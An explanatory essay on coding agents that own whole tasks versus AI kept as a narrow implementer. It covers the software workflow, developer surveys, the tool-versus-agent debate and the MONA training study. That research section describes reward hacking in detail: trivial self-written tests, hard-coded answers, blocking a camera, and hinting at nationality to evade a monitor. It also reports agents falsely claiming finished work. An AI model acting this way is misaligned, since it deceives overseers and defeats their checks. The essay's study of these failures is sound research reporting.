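# Coding agents that own whole tasks, and the case for keeping AI a narrow implementer

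## Tickets, pull requests and coding agents

A coding agent is a language model (the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude) that uses tools in a loop to read code, edit it, run tests and revise its work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) cites surveys by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, in which 31% of developers reported using agents in 2025 and 59% in April 2026, though the later survey was smaller. Vendors sell agents as able to turn a request for a change into finished software. In a rival design, people decide what they want and judge what the change will do, and the AI only writes the code.

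### One change, from complaint to live service

Suppose a calendar app sends reminder emails, and a user complains that they arrive at three in the morning. In many teams the complaint goes first to the product owner, who decides what the team should work on. The title comes from Scrum, a common way of organising software teams. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) makes the product owner accountable for the value of the product and for the order in which the team takes up its work. The product owner is one person, not a committee, and may delegate the work but remains accountable for it. Here the product owner has to decide whether the complaint matters more than the forty other requests on the list, and whether to change the sending time or add an off switch.

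Suppose the choice is to send reminder emails at a better time. The product owner writes a ticket (a written request to change the software) that reads, "Send reminder emails at 9 a.m."

Like most tickets, this one is incomplete. Nine in the morning could mean the time at the company's headquarters, in the time zone the user picked at signup, or wherever the user's phone is today. The ticket also leaves unclear when to send the reminder for an eight o'clock meeting. The implementer, the engineer who picks up the ticket, has to work out requirements that the product owner meant but did not write down. This is called intent recovery. The engineer also has to work out what the change will do to users, other software and operations, beyond anything in the request, which is called consequence reasoning. For example, if every reminder in a time zone goes out at the same minute, the mail servers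 may be overloaded, and if another team's nightly report counts the reminders sent since midnight, its numbers will change.

In Scrum, the developers alone decide how to turn an item into working software, but they renegotiate its scope with the product owner as they learn more. The boundary between these decisions can be hard to find in practice. *AI Coding Agents*, a guide from the conference organiser AI Engineer, draws it according to whether the existing code can answer the question. Investigating the code can show where a program checks a user's permissions, but someone with the authority to do so must decide whether to let in a new class of user. In the calendar app, the code may show that the system stores a time zone for each user, but not whether a traveller wants reminders on home time.

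The code may be only a dozen lines long. The engineer submits it as a pull request, a proposed set of changes that has to pass checks and win approval before it joins the main code. Automated tests run first. Each one runs part of the program on a known input and compares the result with one that somebody chose as correct. An engineer who took "9 a.m." to mean headquarters time will probably write a test that expects the same, and the test will pass. AI Engineer makes the same point about agents, that tests confirm a wrong assumption when the code and the tests both rest on it.

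Next, another engineer reads the change. Google requires review for nearly every change to its code and asks for three approvals. A peer checks that the code does what its author claims and that others can understand it. An owner of that part of the codebase considers whether the change belongs there and whether the team has the expertise to maintain it. Someone the company has certified in the programming language checks style and good practice. One person often gives all three approvals. Google describes its process as more thorough than most companies', and it values review more for keeping the code understandable as it grows than for catching errors.

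Advinans' *What to look for in a code review*, a copy of Google's guide for reviewers, tells reviewers to ask whether a change does what the developer intended and whether that intention is good for users. To answer the second question properly, a reviewer has to go back to the complaint about three in the morning. Reviewers also take on some of the blame for changes they approve. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (Choudhuri, Bird and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft developer says that approving a change "puts my name on it".

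Once the change is approved, the author merges it into the main code and the team deploys it, putting the new version on the machines that serve users. Some defects only show up there. Google's *Canarying Releases* recommends sending a small part of the traffic to the new version first and comparing it with the old one before proceeding or rolling back. If a faulty version fails 20% of requests but receives only 5% of the traffic, 1% of all requests fail while the team finds the problem. For a simple web service, Google suggests watching error codes and response times. Neither would show a problem with a reminder that goes out promptly and without error at nine o'clock headquarters time.

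After deployment, an operator takes over the change, watching the running service and responding when it breaks. In 2016, Google's *Introduction* to site reliability engineering, its name for operations work done by software engineers, attributed roughly 70% of outages to changes in a live system. The operator is responsible for keeping the service up, but Google treats how reliable it should be as a product question, not a technical one, which depends on what users will tolerate and what alternatives they have. A target of 99.99% availability allows about 53 minutes of failure a year, which the team can use to make riskier releases.

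Machines already do much of this last stage. Google wants computers to carry out deployments, partly because people grow tired and inattentive when they do repetitive work. A rollout can pause or reverse itself when errors rise, though people still choose the targets and metrics.

For *Time Warp* (2025), Kumar, Goel and colleagues asked 484 Microsoft developers in mid-2024 how they had spent the previous five days. Coding new features took about 11% of the time, slightly less than meetings and communication at 12%. Debugging took 9%, designing systems 6% and code review 5%. These figures are self-reported and come from one company during a security drive, before agents were widespread, and only 8% of invited developers completed the survey. *Knowledge Activation* (2026) gathers several such studies and concludes that active coding takes up a minority of the week, but one survey it cites puts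 coding above 60% when it includes debugging and refactoring (tidying code without changing what it does). The share therefore depends heavily on what counts as coding. If only new features count, an AI that wrote all of them from perfect descriptions would free up around half a day a week, which partly explains why buyers might want one that does more.

### How a coding agent works

A language model by itself only produces text. The program around it, called the harness, makes it an agent by carrying out the actions it requests. Bolin (2026) explains in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness first assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of tools (one runs commands on the computer, another keeps a written plan), details such as the current folder, and the user's request. The model replies with either a message to the user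 or a request to use a tool, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. If the model requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the output to the prompt and queries the model again. This can repeat hundreds of times before the model returns a message and control passes back to the user.

Given the reminder ticket, an agent would search the code for whatever schedules the emails, read those files, draft a plan, change the sending time and run the tests. If a test failed, the error message would go into the next prompt, and the model would revise its edit. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes the same cycle in the company's own agent as gathering context, taking action and verifying results, with the person free to interrupt at any point.

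According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, the loop ends when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context. In its example, a person asks for a like button, and the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and hands back the result. Agents are often wrong about whether they have finished. In Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers who use agents, 41% said they often met agents that reported a finished job with parts missing or broken.

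A model can take in only so much text at once, so when a long task exceeds that limit, the harness replaces the earlier part of the session with a summary. Anthropic warns that the summary may omit detailed instructions from early in the session, and it advises users to keep lasting rules in a separate file. When an agent works on a ticket, the requester's wishes are likely to be in that early part.

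Code completion, the older kind of tool, suggests the next few lines from the code around the cursor, and the programmer accepts them, changes them or keeps typing. *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025) groups it with chat assistants as "copilots", tools that help a developer but are "not in command". A programmer using completion has already interpreted the ticket and decided which file to open, two steps that an agent may take itself. People also judge more work at one time with an agent. According to *Coding Agents*, an online overview of the field, a person using autocomplete accepts or rejects each suggestion, while a person using an autonomous agent reviews a whole pull request.

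Chen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of tool in an experiment in spring 2025. They recruited 20 students who used GitHub Copilot every week and had never used an agent. Each spent 40 minutes with Copilot and 40 minutes with OpenHands, an open-source agent, on tasks of the same type, such as fixing bugs in real projects. With the agent, the correctness of their work rose by 35% on average and they spent about half as much of their own time, but they were less satisfied with how well they understood what it had produced. The sample was small and agents have improved enormously since, so the size of the gain is mostly of historical interest. Developers still find it hard to understand agents' work, however. In a survey by Wu and colleagues in August and September 2026, 83% of developers reported that agents had reduced their workload, while 59% found it very or extremely demanding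 to understand and review code they had not written.

This machinery doesn't determine how much of a change the agent takes on. The same loop can start from a page of exact requirements or from just the complaint about three in the morning. Anthropic advises users to "Delegate, don't dictate", which means giving Claude context and direction, as they would a capable colleague, and leaving the details to it. AI Engineer recommends deciding separately whether an agent may read files, edit them, run code, publish a proposal, merge it or deploy it. GitHub's agent, for example, can prepare a draft pull request and run the tests but cannot merge its own work.

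### Where developers draw the line

Choudhuri and colleagues asked developers at Microsoft where they did and did not want AI in their work over the next one to three years. The researchers sorted 1,535 answers from 448 people onto a five-level scale of who decides and who acts. At the first level, the AI has no part in the task. At the second it makes suggestions, at the third it produces work that takes effect only after a person signs off, at the fourth it acts unless a person vetoes it, and at the fifth it acts alone. In 74% of the answers, the developer would accept nothing above the third level. Another 10% accepted the fourth, and 16% accepted the fifth.

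The limit depended on the kind of work. For coding, testing and running systems, developers typically said the AI could do the work subject to approval. For design and planning, they typically said it could only make suggestions, and one explained that "misalignment here can derail entire projects". These developers were therefore more willing to hand over the middle of the reminder change than its beginning. Microsoft is keen on AI, so developers elsewhere may be even more cautious, although Choudhuri and colleagues also found that people with more experience of AI tools accepted more autonomy.

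The autonomy developers already give agents follows a similar pattern, but more weakly. Wu and colleagues asked respondents to rate how independently they let agents work on each of 11 activities. Planning had the smallest share of respondents allowing high autonomy, at 34%, and testing had the largest, at 53%. But the activity explained only about 2% of the variation in the ratings, while differences between developers explained 28%, so developers have no settled custom about which steps to hand over. They agree more on what goes wrong. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or headed in the wrong direction. 51% had stepped in because the agent changed more than they requested, and only 34% because of a risky or destructive command. The sample is small and self-selected, but on this evidence the everyday trouble with agents comes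 more from misjudging what the task is than from reckless actions.

However, developers may not get to decide which of these steps, from the user's complaint to monitoring the running service, AI should take over. Employers choose the tools and set the deadlines. If a rival firm hands every step to AI and ships sooner, employers may not be free to choose either.

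## What a narrow implementer is and why it might be safer

A narrow implementer is an AI system that does only one step of a task, turning a specification into code. People choose the goal and judge the consequences. A specification states the required behaviour and constraints in enough detail to build from. For the calendar app, it might read, "Send each reminder at 9 a.m. in the time zone stored in the user's profile. If the event starts before 10 a.m., send it at 6 p.m. the day before. Spread the emails over 15 minutes." Somebody has already asked the product owner about early meetings and considered the load on the mail servers, so the AI only has to write the dozen lines of code.

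An AI with end-to-end ownership would start from the product owner's one-line ticket. It would be responsible for the intended result, which includes working out what people want and delivering a change that works once they use it.

### Three meanings of "narrow"

A system can be narrow in what it receives, what it can do, or what its developer trained it to pursue. People often conflate these when they argue about safety.

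Narrow input means the system receives a specification rather than a goal. For example, it can be told to send reminders at nine without being given the reason users want them at that time.

Narrow authority means the system cannot merge or deploy its code or reach other systems. It might have access only to a copy of the project.

A system has a narrow objective if its developer did not train it on distant outcomes. Developers train many agents by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, receives a numerical reward and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. The reward could depend on whether a reviewer likes the next edit, whether the tests pass after an hour's work, or, for a distant outcome, whether users are still subscribed six months later. Narrowness is a matter of degree, since even an hour is distant compared with a single edit.

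A product can have one of these properties without the others. *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) tested general-purpose models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra, inside three coding agents. Each agent received a user's request as originally written and a copy of the project, and returned a patch (a set of edits) for the researchers to test. The agents had narrow authority because nothing they did could affect the project's real users, but their input was wide and their models could do much more than write code. Conversely, a company could give an agent an exact specification and the passwords to its live service. A developer could also train a model purely on judgements of its next step, and a customer could then put it in charge of a whole product.

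Different people control the three properties. A customer can improve a specification or withdraw a permission in an afternoon, but only the model's developer decides how to train it, and customers rarely learn the details. GitHub's agent, for example, cannot merge its own work. That restriction limits the agent's authority, but the agent may still be working from one-line tickets, and the restriction doesn't show how the developer trained the model.

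### A two-line fix in OpenRefine

One task that Zhou and colleagues collected shows how much a specification can contain that a ticket doesn't. OpenRefine is an open-source program for cleaning up messy tables of data. When importing comma-separated (CSV) or tab-separated (TSV) files, the user can choose whether to trim whitespace, which means removing spaces at the beginning and end of each value. In the ticket, someone reports that importing a TSV file removes these spaces even when trimming is off.

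The unstated requirement is that CSV import must not change. The same importer handles both formats, so an engineer who changed whitespace handling for the whole importer would fix the reported bug but might also alter the data of everyone who imports CSV files.

The developers' actual fix added two lines. OpenRefine reads TSV files with an outside library, which by default removes whitespace from both ends of a value. One new line turns this off for the beginning of the value, and the other turns it off for the end. A new test checks that the whitespace is kept.

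A narrow implementer would receive instructions like these: "When trimming is off, TSV import must keep whitespace at both ends of a value. CSV import must not change. In the TSV branch of the importer, switch off the library's automatic removal." It would have to find the right two settings and write them correctly.

An owner would receive only the complaint. It would have to find out whether the behaviour is a bug or deliberate, whether CSV import does the same thing, whether anyone relies on it, and even what counts as whitespace. In *non-breaking spaces and trim*, a 2022 post to OpenRefine's mailing list, fabius pocus described importing a file with a non-breaking space (a character that prevents a line break) at the end of a value. The trim option at import left the space in place, but OpenRefine's separate trim command removed it, and another member confirmed that the two work differently.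 An owner that assumed trimming worked the same way everywhere could easily "correct" this difference and surprise people who depend on it.

This ticket is not unusually vague. Across 163 tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the request left out an average of 4.5 requirements that mattered to the implementation, and missing them was the most common reason agents failed. They had interviewed ten engineers about what they need to know before starting, and sorted the answers into six kinds, including the purpose of a feature, naming conventions and the exact meaning of a data structure. However, they worked out each task's requirements afterwards, with AI help, from the code that the developers eventually merged, so some may be choices the developers happened to make rather than real requirements. For example, CSV import may have stayed the same because somebody decided it should or because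 nobody thought about it.

Whoever writes the narrow implementer's specification first has to read the code to find the CSV problem. For a two-line fix, that may well be most of the work.

### From a line to an area of the product

The same fix could reach an AI as a job of almost any size.

| Job | What the AI receives | What it has to decide |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a line | Code in the TSV branch, with the cursor halfway through a setting | The rest of the line |
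| Make a specified edit | "In the TSV branch, switch off the library's removal of whitespace" | Which settings do this |
| Meet a specification | "With trimming off, TSV import keeps whitespace. CSV import does not change" | Where and how to change the code |
| Resolve a ticket | "TSV import strips whitespace when trimming is off" | What else must stay the same, and when the job is done |
| Achieve an outcome | "Users complain that importing alters their data" | Which complaints point to real faults, and which to fix |
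| Look after an area | "Take care of importing" | What to work on, and whether earlier changes helped |

A narrow implementer makes the edits it is told to make or writes code to meet a specification. An AI begins to own a task when it is asked to resolve a ticket or do something broader, because it then supplies some of the requirements itself.

The boundary between a narrow implementer and an owner is blurry because no specification is complete. Even "keep whitespace" leaves open whether a non-breaking space counts. How the AI handles a question the specification doesn't answer is a better guide than the specification's length. A narrow implementer asks a person, while an owner picks an answer and carries on.

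This scale measures only input, whereas the five levels in the Microsoft survey described earlier measured how much a person has to approve. The two can vary independently. An agent might be responsible for all importing while a person approves each change, or it might make small, specified edits that go live without review.

### Tools, services and approval

The idea of making AI safer by giving it less to do is older than coding agents. In 2012 the charity evaluator GiveWell declined to recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity concerned with the dangers of superhuman AI. One reason, Karnofsky wrote in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, was that the institute had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. Both calculate which action would score highest on some measure. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user what it found, including the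 likely effects and the other options. Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one. Nothing in that process would lead it to trick a driver who dislikes the route into taking it.

*Tools versus agents* illustrates the difference with an AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, killing everyone and curing all diseases. An agent would carry out whichever plan scored higher, but a tool would leave the choice to a person who can see what is wrong with the first.

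Karnofsky expected advanced AI to work as a tool by default, since nearly all software did. According to *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the institute that a tool AI would be hard to build and was not obviously the right design. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern argues that tools will lose out to agents because agents are more capable and efficient.

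A coding agent that can only submit pull requests is somewhere between a tool and an autonomous agent. It constantly opens files and runs commands, but it works on a copy of the project and its result is a proposal. Karnofsky allowed for this kind of thing when he suggested that a tool could have a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data. The comparison with Google Maps is weaker once the code is merged. A driver sees every turn and can stop at any time, but merged code runs by itself, perhaps millions of times, in situations the reviewer never imagined.

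Karnofsky's tool is narrow only in authority. It can receive a goal as wide as preventing suffering, and it analyzes consequences as thoroughly as any agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) limits the task instead. It describes advanced AI as a growing collection of services, each of which does a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part. One of the services is developing new services, so the collection can become extremely capable without any single system that pursues goals across the whole world. Knowledge of history and medicine improves a translation service, but its job is still only to translate. Writing code to a specification would fit naturally into such a collection.

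Narrowing the objective requires a change in training. *MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), a 2025 paper by Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, proposes such a change and tests it on a coding task, among others.

The case for the narrow implementer rests on three premises: training that stops at the next step puts less pressure on a model to learn how to steer events, the specification limits the damage from the model's mistakes, and people judge the consequences. Each premise faces a serious objection.

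### Training on the next step

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour earns reward, including reward hacking, which means earning a high reward in a way the designers would not want if they understood it. Some hacks take a single step, as when a chatbot flatters a user who then rates the answer highly. Others take several steps, and an early step that looks harmless helps earn reward later. Farquhar and colleagues worry more about multi-step hacks, because a longer sequence offers more ways to cheat and its early steps can undermine the checks on later ones.

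Ordinary reinforcement learning encourages such sequences by design. It credits an action with r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the action's own reward, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number from 0 to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. An action that earns nothing now but makes r₃ large will still become more common. MONA sets γ to zero, which removes the later rewards, and adds an approval score A, so the action is credited with r₁ + A. An overseer sets A by predicting how useful the action will be, without looking at what happens afterwards.

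The agent can therefore still learn long plans, but its foresight comes from the overseer. Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call this "foresight-via-reward" in *MONA*, their blog post about the paper, and contrast it with the "foresight-via-optimization" of ordinary training. The paper also proves, in a simplified causal model, that a MONA agent has an incentive to influence its current step and the overseer's approval of that step, but nothing later. The agent still has an incentive to fool the overseer.

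The coding experiment used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small model from 2024, and 1,149 short Python problems, 649 for training and 500 for evaluation. For each problem, the model first wrote ten tests and then wrote code to pass them. A fixed copy of the same model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. The code's score was the fraction of those tests it passed, minus a small penalty for length, and it counted ten times as much as the tests' score. Farquhar and colleagues also kept a separate, more thorough set of tests out of training. They trained ten agents with each method, using the same rewards. Since the model was already good at such problems, they prompted it to be a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

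Suppose the model writes thorough tests that score 1.0, then writes code that passes seven out of ten of them. Ignoring the small penalties and taking γ as 1, ordinary training credits the tests with 0.1 × 1.0 + 0.7 = 0.8. If the model instead writes trivial tests that score 0.9, and its code passes them all, the credit is 0.1 × 0.9 + 1.0 = 1.09, so ordinary training favours the trivial tests. MONA compares only the first terms, 0.1 and 0.09, so it favours the thorough tests.

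The agents behaved as this arithmetic predicts. After about 500 training steps, an ordinarily trained agent asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, checking that 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 comes back as 1, 2, 3, 4, 5. Its code returned every list unchanged and passed all ten. The MONA agent called Python's sorting function. Overall, MONA agents earned less training reward, but their code did better on the separate tests.

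In this experiment, the agent wrote both the code and the tests that served as its specification. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were easy to pass. An agent that owns a whole ticket is in the same position whenever it decides what counts as a fix. MONA changes the training to remove the incentive to write an easy specification. A narrow implementer can't write an easy specification because somebody else writes it.

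The result depends partly on the model that scores the tests. In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) pointed out that trivial tests are still correct, so a reward for correctness alone gives no reason to avoid them. Lindner replied that the model probably gave more comprehensive tests higher scores, although its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. MONA removed the advantage of trivial tests, but thorough ones probably won because the model scored them higher. Lindner considers this scoring realistic, since a human overseer would also find ten identical tests strange.

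In the paper's simplest experiment, an agent on a small grid is supposed to push one box into a hole while a camera watches, but it can block the camera with a box and then score twice. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculates from the released data that the agent cheated 91.5% of the time after ordinary training. After MONA with a perfect overseer, it never cheated and did the intended thing 99.9% of the time. Heath then replaced the overseer with a model that had learned to predict good behaviour from examples. The best of these agents never cheated either, but it did the intended thing only 11.9% of the time. Heath blames the short training, which lasted at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original. Agents that have barely learned the task may also not have learned to cheat, so it is too early to say that an imperfect overseer is safe.

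The main objection to this premise is that the underlying model is general anyway. A company that wants a narrow implementer will probably start from a model trained on much of the internet and on many kinds of task, some of them long. Putting a specification in the prompt doesn't undo that training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA offers no guarantees. A model might have picked up goals of its own and choose a single action that commits its future self to them, even though MONA's training doesn't reward this.

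The grid experiment offers some evidence on the other side. The researchers also started MONA training from an agent that always cheated, and the training removed the habit. But that agent was a small network that could not reason about its own situation. Drexler's translator shows that a system with broad knowledge can have a narrow job, but it doesn't show that any particular product was built that way.

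This premise therefore supports narrowing a model's objective but offers little support for narrowing its input, because a model that has learned to pursue distant outcomes keeps that tendency when it is given a tidy specification. Customers also have little reason to assume that their agent had MONA-style training. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because it can reduce performance and because developers could still catch and fix most reward hacking.

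### Mistakes within a specification

The second premise doesn't depend on the model's training. If the specification limits the change to TSV files, a patch that alters CSV import is wrong, and a reviewer can see this without knowing anything about OpenRefine's users. A reviewer who has only the ticket might take the same patch for a sensible generalisation. For training, Farquhar and colleagues similarly advise making each step no larger than the overseer can judge accurately. A two-line edit is easier to judge than a month of work maintaining the importers.

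But a specification of what the AI should do doesn't limit what it can do, so this premise also needs narrow authority. Farquhar and colleagues think restricting an agent to low-risk actions is sensible but hard to do well outside simple environments, because there are usually many ways to get the same result. For instance, an agent that cannot delete a file may be able to overwrite it with an empty one.

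An agent can also meet a specification and defeat its purpose. In the coding experiment, some agents wrote functions that checked for each test input and returned the expected answer, without solving the problem. This takes only one step, so MONA doesn't prevent it, and the researchers relied on the penalty for long code to discourage it. Lindner argues that such tricks are easier to spot than ones spread over several steps. A reviewer who reads the code would probably notice a list of hard-coded answers, but wouldn't if they only checked that the tests pass.

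The harder problem is that narrow parts can steer outcomes when combined. Another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments shows how. A model summarised made-up loan applications and then decided, from the summary alone, whether to accept each one. The applicant's nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while comparing income with expenses predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through tone, for example by describing the same finances more gloomily for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It did not learn to do this when trained with MONA.

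The researchers then gave the summaries to a second model, which they did not train, and rewarded the first model according to the second one's decisions. The hints about nationality came back because approval now depended on what the second model did with the summaries. One model only wrote summaries and the other only accepted or rejected applicants, but together they took nationality into account, although nobody had asked either to do so. A software company would recreate this problem if it trained a model to write specifications and rewarded it whenever a coding model's patch passed the tests.

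Filan raises a related case in which an AI hands part of its work to another optimiser, such as a program or a company. The overseer approves, knowing that the optimiser will meet its specification but not how. Lindner agrees that the overseer has then effectively approved whatever means the optimiser finds. With software, this can happen without a second AI. Suppose the specification for the calendar app is to try different times for sending reminders and keep the one that gets the most users to open the app. The code might be short, correct and easy to review, but the finished program might select three in the morning because people open the app when a reminder wakes them.

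Drexler argues that a system of many services need not behave like a single agent, and that collusion between the services is fragile and easy to disrupt. But he accepts that preventing agent-like behaviour from emerging needs further study. The bound on errors is therefore strongest when an implementer makes one specified change that a person reviews. It weakens as companies connect more implementers or ask them to build software that makes its own choices.

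### When people judge the consequences

The last premise is that people should decide whether a change is a good idea, because they will live with the results and know things that aren't in the code. It helps that judging is often easier than doing. Lindner told Filan that he could recognise a great research proposal he would never have come up with himself. If the same is true of software, people could oversee an implementer that is a better programmer than they are.

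An agent that needs approval for each step will miss good ideas when nobody can see their merit. Farquhar and colleagues use the example of AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant, and a system trained with MONA would probably not have learned to play it. Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks this example overstates the problem, since Lee and the commentators took the move seriously once they saw it. In ordinary software the loss may be small, because the team that maintains the code has little use for a brilliant change nobody understands.

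People can also approve the wrong thing. Filan describes an argument by Richard Ngo about an AI that is writing a book. The overseer reads the first paragraph, predicts that the finished book will sell well, and approves, without realising that it will sell well because it is skilful propaganda. This danger arises when an overseer can predict the good result but not the bad way of reaching it. An overseer who can predict both, or neither, is safe in this respect. Lindner thinks the problem is uncommon. It seems more common in software, where a product owner can often predict that a change will raise sales without knowing how it will affect the people who buy.

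A narrow implementer doesn't protect people from mistakes in their own instructions. Suppose someone read the OpenRefine ticket carelessly and wrote, "When trimming is off, keep whitespace in all imported files." An implementer that ignores consequences would change CSV import exactly as specified and write a test to confirm it. An agent that owned the whole task might have looked at how people use CSV import and stopped. The same obedience is useful to anyone who wants harmful software, and Gwern notes that people can misuse even a tool AI that is perfectly safe in itself.

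One response is to let the implementer reason about consequences but not act on its conclusions. It could report that the specification would change CSV import for everyone, then wait for an answer. This is close to Karnofsky's original tool, which was supposed to tell the user an action's likely effects. It makes the narrow design less simple, because a model that can give this warning must understand users and other software nearly as well as an owner would. The implementer is then narrow mainly in what it is allowed to do, and the person who receives the warning needs the time and knowledge to deal with it.

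## What coding-agent companies sell and what customers buy

Companies that sell coding agents promise to take up as little of that person's time as possible. They have advertised agents for larger and larger jobs, from fixing a single reported bug in 2024 to handling whole areas of a product by late 2026. Their sales have also grown enormously. It is less clear whether customers are paying for the AI's judgement about what to build, because they also get better models and faster coding, and need fewer outside contractors.

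### From a single issue to a standing job

In March 2024 Scott Wu, chief executive of the start-up Cognition, announced a coding agent in *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu 2024). He called Devin a "tireless, skilled teammate" that could "independently complete tasks for you to review". The tasks were small. Given a link to an issue on GitHub, a site where many projects keep their code and bug reports, Devin would set up the project, find the relevant code, and write and test a fix. It could also build a simple website and put it online. On a benchmark of real GitHub issues it resolved about one in seven, far more than any earlier system but too few to justify calling it a software engineer.

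Devin went on general sale in December 2024. Customers still had to work out which tasks were worth handing over, so in May 2025 Cognition added a traffic-light indicator showing Devin's reported confidence of finishing a task.

OpenAI launched its Codex agent the same month. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches Codex*, a developer typed a request, and the agent worked for one to thirty minutes on an isolated copy of the project, without internet access. The developer could not redirect it while it worked. It then returned its changes with a record of the tests it had run. OpenAI advised users to split their work into well-defined tasks and run several agents at once, which is close to using Codex as a narrow implementer. Users could not yet assign Codex a ticket directly from the issue tracker where their team kept its tickets, though OpenAI planned to allow this. One early customer,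 the email company Superhuman, let product managers make small code changes through Codex. They could tell the agent directly what they wanted, without an engineer in between who might notice what the request had left out.

By 2026, issue-tracker companies were selling their own coding agents. In *Now Linear writes the code, too*, Karri Saarinen explains how the agent in Linear, a popular tracker, turns a ticket into a pull request. The agent starts with the original request, the discussion around it, earlier product decisions and information about the affected customers. Linear is selling intent recovery, since many of the requirements missing from a ticket are somewhere in that material, and an engineer who uses a separate coding tool has to collect and re-enter them.

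Linear also lets a team start the agent automatically during triage, when new tickets are first sorted. The agent investigates each ticket, and if it is confident of a fix, it writes one and asks an engineer to review it. In the calendar app example, the agent could finish a change to the sending time before the product owner had considered an off switch. The product owner could still reject the change, but choosing freely between two options is harder when one is already built. Saarinen reports that Linear's own team merged almost 700 of the agent's pull requests in a month, and stresses that each team decides "how far it goes" before the work comes back to a person.

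In September, Cognition's *Do it all with Devin* (2026) announced that Devin, too, could start work from an event in Slack (a workplace chat program), GitHub or Linear. Cognition expects agents to become "proactive by default", engineers to act as architects who set goals and priorities, and computing budgets to be allocated automatically to the most valuable uses. The last two predictions conflict somewhat, because deciding where the budget goes is a large part of setting priorities.

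That autumn, companies began to offer agents that don't need a ticket. OpenAI had already introduced ChatGPT Work, an office agent built on Codex, in July. OpenAI's *ChatGPT is now a partner for your most ambitious work* (2026) promised that it could "turn a goal into finished work". On 29 September OpenAI introduced Dots, which its *Introducing dots* describes as "always-on agents built to handle everything". According to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI unveils ‘Dots’ AI agents just a day after delaying model over safety*, chief executive Sam Altman said that users could give a Dot a responsibility and let it keep working. Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s Dots are always-on agents that can investigate, build, and act across 4,000 apps* (2026) gives the example of a Dot that investigates a bug as soon as somebody mentions it in Slack. OpenAI's Japanese announcement, *dots のご紹介* (2026), says that users will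 see the real value of Dots when one delivers work they had not yet thought to request.

Anthropic's Claude Duet, released on 21 October, is more cautious. It watches a user's connected apps and raises whatever seems to need attention, but CNA's *Anthropic unveils Claude Duet AI agent app* notes that it needs approval for sensitive actions and that Anthropic admits it can misjudge what is urgent. International Business Times' *Anthropic Launches Claude Duet, an Always-On AI Agent App That Works for You* adds that only the user can mark a task as complete. Duet can build web apps, but Anthropic aims it at professionals and small businesses, so it is weak evidence of what software teams want.

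Cognition's version is specifically for software. *Cognition launches Devin Bots to compete with OpenAI's Dots and Anthropic's Duet* (Shao, 2026) describes a Devin Bot as a manager for teams of Devin agents on projects that last days or weeks. It joins the customer's Slack as a member of the team, remembers what happened weeks ago, and contacts people when it gets stuck or needs a decision. If a customer asked for an Android version of an iPhone app, the Bot would divide the work among agents and then update the Android app as the iPhone app changed.

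On 3 December, Cognition (2026) wrote that agents could now work as "a team of coworkers, not just as an assistant you hand individual tasks to". The company had already called Devin a teammate in 2024, when Devin could fix one issue in seven, so the word means little, but the assignments have changed. Cognition says a Bot can stay on top of "an entire area of your software", which is the widest job on the scale in the previous section.

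The announcement gives three examples of what Bots already do. They keep Android apps matched to their iPhone versions, turn "every bug report into a shipped fix", and hold P99 latency under 150 milliseconds, meaning that 99% of requests get a response within that time. The first and last tasks have unusually good specifications, because the iPhone app shows what the Android app should do and a machine can measure latency. Bug reports are less reliable specifications, because some describe deliberate behaviour. A sensible Bot would leave those reports alone, but it would then be deciding what counts as a bug, which is normally up to the product owner. The announcement has no figures on how often customers disagree with a Bot's decisions.

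Customers also keep more control than the marketing implies. *Cognition Launches Devin on AWS Transform*, a press release from the same day carried by Business News This Week, says that Bots can take on "entire projects", such as modernising old programs across thousands of files. But the product delivers the work as separate pull requests with test results attached, and the customer's engineers decide what to merge and deploy. The Bot therefore takes on a very broad task with fairly limited authority. The old program also serves as a specification for the new one, so modernisation is much easier to hand over than a vague complaint. Teams can choose to let a Bot merge low-risk edits automatically, according to UA.News' *Cognition startup unveils Devin Bots tool for managing AI agents*.

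### What the sales figures can show

Cognition has raised money three times in 2026 and each time published its run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. The first two rows below come from The Decoder's *AI coding agent Devin maker Cognition more than doubles its valuation* (2026), and the others come from Cognition's announcements.

| Date | Valuation | Run-rate revenue |
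|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | $10 billion | – |
| May 2026 | over $26 billion | $492 million |
| September 2026 | $48 billion | almost $900 million |
| December 2026 | $78 billion | over $1.4 billion |

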